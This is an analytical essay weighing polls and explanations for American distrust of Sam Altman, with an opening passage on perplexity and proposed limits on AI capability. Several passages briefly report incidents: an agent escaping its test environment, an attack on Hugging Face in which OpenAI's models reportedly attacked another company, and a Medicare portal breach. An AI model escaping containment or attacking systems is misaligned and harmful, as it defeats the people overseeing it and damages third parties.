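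Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, and the model was as uncertain as if it had four equally likely words to choose from. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

The measure is practical because it gives a single number, and laboratories could compare their models if they agreed on the same test passages and the same way of counting. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did. AI therefore passed humans on this scale years ago, long before it could do most of their work, so the human score can't be used to decide where to put the limit. A company can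 also make a model much more capable after its initial training, for instance by letting it reason for longer, without improving its perplexity much.

OpenAI partly deals with this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start after the October cases. But as Constantin pointed out, OpenAI does not say in the post where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

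The main reason to believe Altman and Brockman is that OpenAI has already given something up. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment. They wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind its rivals. This is a real problem, and Altman had already raised it at the United Nations in September, so he did not invent the idea for the occasion. However, OpenAI paused after an escape, just as it had paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face.

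In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the post a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". This is harsh, but he had noticed a real weakness. A limit that can rise whenever companies feel more confident in their safety measures may never stop them from doing anything, particularly if they judge when to raise it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion and wished someone could do something about it.

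Landymore's joke is a little unfair, since OpenAI can't slow its competitors by itself. But it can slow its own work, and Amodei had announced a delay at Anthropic a few hours earlier. Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for, and six weeks is not long either. But unlike the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed, Anthropic's plan includes numbers and dates, so anyone can check whether the company keeps to it.

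## What polls and comparisons show

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they like Altman and whether they trust him, but seldom why. The answers still help in choosing between the four explanations, which differ on how he should compare with other executives and on where and when he should be unpopular.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Should Altman score worse than other technology executives? | Should the distrust be mainly American? | Should it move after particular events? |
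|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism of powerful technology bosses | No, if they are equally famous | Yes, as Altman put it | Slowly, and for all of them together |
| His own record | Yes, among people who know about it | No | Yes, after revelations about him |
| The costs of building AI | No worse than the heads of other companies that build data centres | Partly, since memory prices rose everywhere | Yes, when bills and prices rise |
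| Fear of AI | Worse than executives outside AI, but not his direct rivals | No, it should follow fear of AI | Yes, after accidents and warnings |

Comparing Altman with other heads of AI companies is the most useful test, because only his record gives people a reason to single him out from them. In the other three explanations, he is typical of some group. If people rate him about the same as the others in a poll, that counts against the explanation based on his record, but it doesn't show which of the other three is right.

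### Young adults and nine executives

In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll of about 1,000 young adults, Altman did better than most of the nine executives on the list. TechSpot gave these results:

| Executive | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% |
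| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir (chief executive) | 19% |

Wilkins reported the share of the same respondents who did not trust each executive, which was 69% for Altman, 70% for Musk, 71% for Zuckerberg, 79% for Thiel and 81% for Karp. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* put Altman's figure at "about 75%", which is probably a mistake, since the 69% who did not trust him and the 31% who did, as reported by TechSpot, add up to 100%.

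The margin of error on Altman's 69% is 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000), or about 2.9 percentage points, for a simple random sample. The true uncertainty in a poll like this is usually somewhat larger. The differences between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are therefore too small to rank them, and Altman's four-point gap from Nadella could also be chance. But he was seven points ahead of Amodei, and the margin of error on that gap is only about four points even if people's answers about the two men were unrelated. He was even further ahead of Thiel and Karp.

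Young Americans do not seem to distrust Altman more than his peers, which is what his explanation predicts. At least 65% of respondents distrusted each person on the list.

Some respondents may have distrusted Amodei only because they didn't know who he was, so the result doesn't show that they think he is less honest than Altman. Differences in fame could easily account for the seven-point gap between the two men, but not for the whole ranking, because Musk is much better known than Nadella and did worse.

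All nine executives were also involved with AI, and the question was about AI. A respondent who feared the technology might have distrusted anyone in charge of it, even someone with a spotless record. To separate that fear from scepticism of powerful companies, the pollsters would have needed to include the head of a large firm that has little to do with AI, and to ask about responsible conduct in general.

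### Most Americans have no opinion of him

Among Americans of all ages, most are either unfamiliar with Altman or neutral about him. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 October, 65% were unfamiliar with him, 22% had an unfavourable opinion and 13% a favourable one. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults in April, 31% were unfamiliar with him, 24% knew of him but were neutral, 28% had an unfavourable opinion and 18% a favourable one.

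Between 20% and 30% of the public therefore saw Altman as the "bad guy" that Shamani asked about. In the October survey, 45% had an unfavourable opinion of AI, while fewer than that had any opinion of Altman, favourable or unfavourable.

To compare him fairly with people who are more or less famous, it helps to leave out everyone without an opinion. In October that leaves the 35% who liked or disliked Altman, of whom 22 in every 35, or 63%, disliked him. Verasight published its April results for other executives separately, in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) and *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026). The same calculation for each of them gives this:

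| Executive | No opinion, April | Unfavourable among the rest, April | No opinion, October | Unfavourable among the rest, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 55% | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Musk | 19% | 58% | 8% | 61% |
| Zuckerberg | – | – | 20% | 66% |
| Amodei | 74% | 52% | 83% | 67% |
| Huang | 70% | 40% | – | – |

The October figures strongly favor Altman. Four executives with very different histories all fall between 61% and 67%. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people, as it did in an earlier survey, the margin of error is about five points for Altman and seven for Amodei. With margins that wide, the survey gives no reason to think that people who know Altman dislike him more than people who know Amodei dislike Amodei.

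The April figures are worse for Altman. He was about as unpopular as Musk, but nine or ten points more unpopular than Amodei and 21 points more unpopular than Huang, and both gaps are too large to be chance. Verasight asked its questions in the same month The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman, and some weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a contract. If his record ever affected his public image, the effect should have appeared in these figures.

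Amodei looked much worse in October than in April, perhaps because his warnings in September put people off. The surveys also differed. Verasight's April survey let people say they were neutral, so someone with mild doubts about Amodei could have chosen that answer. They couldn't have done so in October if Navigator made respondents pick a side. Few people had an opinion of him in either month, and those who did probably follow AI news more closely than most.

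Huang is a better comparison, because 55% of adults had heard of him in April, against 69% for Altman. His ratings are also hard to reconcile with Altman's explanation. He runs a powerful technology company, since Nvidia supplies most of the AI industry's hardware and TechSpot describes it as the world's largest company by market value. Yet more adults had a favourable opinion of him (18%) than an unfavourable one (12%).

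Huang differs from Altman in other ways. Nvidia sells chips mostly to other companies, and Huang is not known for predicting that his products might kill everyone. Some of his admirers may also own Nvidia shares. Any of these could lead people to like one powerful executive more than another, but Altman's answer to Shamani did not account for them.

In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll, however, respondents trusted Huang slightly less than Altman. They were all under 35, which may partly explain why the result differs. People may also like Huang well enough without trusting him to act responsibly on AI. If so, Altman's explanation works much better for trust than for favourability, and Shamani had asked him about something closer to favourability.

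### Americans used to like most technology bosses

Americans' opinion of technology companies had clearly begun to fall by 2019, but their opinion of the people who ran them did not immediately follow. Fortune (2020) commissioned a SurveyMonkey poll of 1,276 adults in June 2020 and found that Zuckerberg was the only head of a big technology company whom more people disliked than liked, by 14 points. More people liked than disliked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, by 29 points.

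This complicates Altman's explanation. Americans had been losing faith in the technology industry for years by then, but they still judged its leaders individually. Zuckerberg, the exception, had been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Young adults' distrust of Nadella and Pichai, neither of whom has been involved in anything like Altman's dismissal, suggests that suspicion of executives may have become more general since 2020. But executives are less likely to be rated well on responsible conduct on AI than on favourability, and nobody asked about their conduct on AI in 2020.

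Polls show that many Americans think technology companies are too powerful. In a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, published in Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 61% said that these companies had too much influence in Washington and 19% said they did not. Asked who benefits most from the president's AI policies, 49% chose "Big Tech" and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported a similar finding from a YouGov survey of 1,275 people in July.

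Both sponsors wanted answers like these. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and YouGov did its survey for the Little Tech Association, which represents those companies' smaller competitors. Still, the question about influence in Washington was straightforward.

A third survey bears more directly on Altman's point about who should hold power over AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies or the federal government should lead on safety standards. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 24% preferred the companies and 62% the government, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The question mentioned that the risks could affect national security, which probably raised support for the government. But respondents weren't given the name of any company or executive,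 so their answers can't have been a judgement of Altman alone.

### The statement against Anthropic

If Americans distrust whoever runs a leading AI company, Altman's rivals should attract similar hostility as they become more prominent. Anthropic is a test case because it has tried harder than any other large AI company to be known for caution.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement that Altman signed in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to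 advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The thousand signers chose to take part, whereas pollsters select respondents to resemble the country. Many of them have followed AI for years. Their signatures are evidence that Anthropic has serious critics, but they don't measure how many Americans agree.

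Altman could reasonably cite the statement in his defence. The charge against Anthropic is much like the older one against OpenAI, that a company founded on caution broke its promises once it had competitors and investors, yet the two companies have very different leaders. Either running an AI company pushes people into this behaviour, or experts expect it of anyone who runs one.

However, the signers objected to particular decisions. People may distrust both Altman and Amodei because of what each did, and if so, Altman's explanation is wrong about both men.

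The public seems to have thought rather well of Anthropic earlier in the year. It ranked 15th of 100 companies in the annual Axios Harris Poll on reputation, published in May (Axios, 2026). Some of that goodwill came from a dispute in which OpenAI took the other side. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), from the same month, several people praised Anthropic's position on military and surveillance uses of AI, while Palantir and xAI, Musk's AI company, drew the most criticism. Most respondents, though, didn't know enough about the companies to tell them apart.

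That last finding may be the most important one for Altman, because his explanation works best for people who can't distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic.

### India and other countries

Altman's explanation to Shamani was about Americans, so it matters whether people elsewhere are less suspicious. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey (Ipsos, 2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. This fits the contrast implied by Shamani's question, but the nervousness is not unique to Americans.

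Pew Research Center found much the same in a 2025 survey of 25 countries. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea, which also has powerful technology companies. About half of Brazilians were also mainly concerned, which fits less well with the enthusiasm Ipsos found in Latin America. The two pollsters ask different questions, and small differences between countries are best ignored.

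None of these figures measures opinion of Altman. An Indian student who is excited about AI might think he is a fraud, and an Italian who is nervous about it might never have heard of him. India's position as the largest market for ChatGPT doesn't show that Indians like him either, since plenty of Americans use Facebook and dislike Zuckerberg.

Indian writers have been willing to criticise him. After Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) asked whether the warnings were a "convenient business ploy" in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian news site Newslaundry. They concluded that the heads of AI companies might be trying to fool everyone and that AI might also kill everyone.

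Their article is only one opinion, but it expresses the same suspicion that Altman attributed to Americans. It directs that suspicion at "the AI bosses" as a group and makes no special complaint about Altman. His explanation therefore seems more plausible, except for the part about Americans.

Even if Altman is much more popular in India than in the United States, that would not show which explanation is right. Indians are further from the American data centres that push up electricity bills in places like Ohio. If they are also less afraid of AI, they have less reason to resent the people who sell it. Asking people in both countries the same questions about Altman, and the reasons for their answers, would be much more useful than comparing general attitudes in the two countries.

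### What Americans think of AI

The fear explanation at least has the right ingredients, because more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out those that anyone could sign up for. All five had more negative answers than positive ones:

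- Pew found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Another 37% took the middle option.
- Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% the opposite.
- In an Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The other two surveys came from Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

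Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". He takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, which is fair if "risk" includes very small ones. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think will almost certainly never happen.

AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

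The way pollsters ask sometimes changes the result, despite Roser's title. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters in July, in which 56% had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one. Navigator's October survey was almost even, at 46% to 45%. But in an NBC News poll of registered voters in March, 26% were positive and 46% negative, so more than a quarter gave neither answer.

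The negative share is nearly the same in the NBC and Navigator polls. They differ mostly in the positive share, perhaps because people without strong feelings, many of whom use AI every week, say "favourable" when a pollster gives them no comfortable middle option. So opposition to AI is probably firmer than support for it, but a large part of the public has not made up its mind.

The balance of opinion, positive views minus negative ones, can also exaggerate the hostility. Fortune (2026) used the NBC figures to report that Americans like AI less than they like Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. AI had a balance of minus 20 points and the agency minus 18. But 56% of voters viewed the agency negatively, compared with 46% for AI. The agency's balance was better only because more voters also viewed it positively.

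Opinion about jobs is more one-sided. In the Pew survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, while 5% expected it to increase them (Tangermann, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, 2026). Even among people aged 65 and over, the group least likely to expect losses, the figure was 63% (Axios, *AI optimism fades among young adults*, 2026). In a separate poll cited in the same Axios article, 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. That is far more than the employment data suggest, but people who believe this happened have an obvious grievance against the heads of AI companies.

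It may not be a grievance against Altman in particular, and the timing of these opinions makes them hard to tie to anything he did.

### Before and after the bad news

The share of Americans in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023. Nearly all of the increase came in the first months after the release of ChatGPT. The figure has hardly moved since, and was 52% in 2026. Tangermann described concern as skyrocketing, based on the difference between the 2021 and 2026 figures.

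During those months, Altman also told Congress that AI could go "quite wrong" and signed the extinction statement, so his warnings may have contributed to the increase along with the product. His dismissal in November 2023, the Pentagon agreement and The New Yorker's investigation all came later, and none of them made Americans noticeably more worried about AI on this measure. That would be expected if people judge Altman separately from the technology.

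The attack on Hugging Face can't explain Pew's 2026 figure either. Pew did its interviews from 22 to 28 June, before the attack in July and well before the breach of Australia's Medicare portal became known outside OpenAI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, done earlier in June, 82% of respondents already agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. The incidents seem to have confirmed a fear that many people already had, although a statement like that is easy to agree with.

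Gallup (2026) recorded a larger shift. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. Gallup did the survey in early May, so the summer's accidents didn't cause the rise. Rising memory prices, data centres and worries about jobs are possible causes, but an annual survey can't separate them.

Navigator Research's surveys are closer together. In its *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, 49% had a favourable view of AI. That share fell to 42% by September 2026, then rose to 46% in October. The unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45% between September and October, a drop just large enough that chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Between those two surveys, President Trump held a summit with the heads of AI companies, and Republicans' favourable share rose by seven points. If opinion of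 AI can recover that quickly after a month of alarming headlines, a single bad week for Altman may not matter much either.

Polls about Altman himself are harder to compare over time. In June 2025, 50% of voters had an unfavourable opinion of him and 14% a favourable one, according to Tech Oversight Project's *National Survey Results* (2025). In the same group's December survey, 30% had an unfavourable opinion and 26% a favourable one. The difference does not necessarily mean that opinion of him improved.

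But Zuckerberg's unfavourable rating fell from 74% to 49% between the same two surveys, although he had done nothing to explain such a large improvement. The group had changed pollsters. The first pollster had also told 541 voters beforehand that the questions were about "executives of big tech companies", which may have made some of them more critical.

Zuckerberg can serve as a yardstick here, because anything that makes one pollster's respondents harsher should affect both men. Among people with an opinion, the unfavourable shares were:

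| Survey | Altman | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 78% | 83% |
| December 2025 | 53% | 60% |
| October 2026 | 63% | 66% |

Altman did slightly better than Zuckerberg in each survey. Between the second and third surveys, he signed the Pentagon contract, The New Yorker published its investigation, Musk's lawsuit went to trial and OpenAI's models attacked another company. If those events had badly damaged his reputation, he should have fallen behind Zuckerberg, or at least lost most of his lead. His lead shrank from about six points to three, a change well within the margin of error.

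This is evidence against the idea that the scandals of 2026 made Altman a "bad guy", but earlier scandals could have done so, since all three surveys came after his dismissal. Zuckerberg may also have become less popular for reasons unrelated to Altman, which would hide a fall in Altman's standing.

Party politics affects these comparisons too. In October, Musk's net favourability was plus 31 among Republicans but minus 20 among all respondents. OpenAI's reputation has also become more partisan. Republicans scored it one point higher than Democrats did in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll, and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios links the change across the industry to the new administration and to advances in AI. Altman spent part of that time promoting data centres alongside Trump, and some Democrats may hold this against him without knowing or caring how he runs OpenAI.

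A regular survey with unchanged wording would help most. For its *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker*, YouGov asks between 1,125 and 1,547 adults the same questions about him every quarter. But quarterly surveys are too far apart to separate the effects of the Pentagon agreement and The New Yorker's article, which came out within about six weeks of each other.

The effect of the remark about accepting "some bad things" is also hard to test. Politico published it on 4 October, when Navigator had one day of interviewing left, so almost everyone in that survey had given their opinion of Altman before they could have heard the remark.
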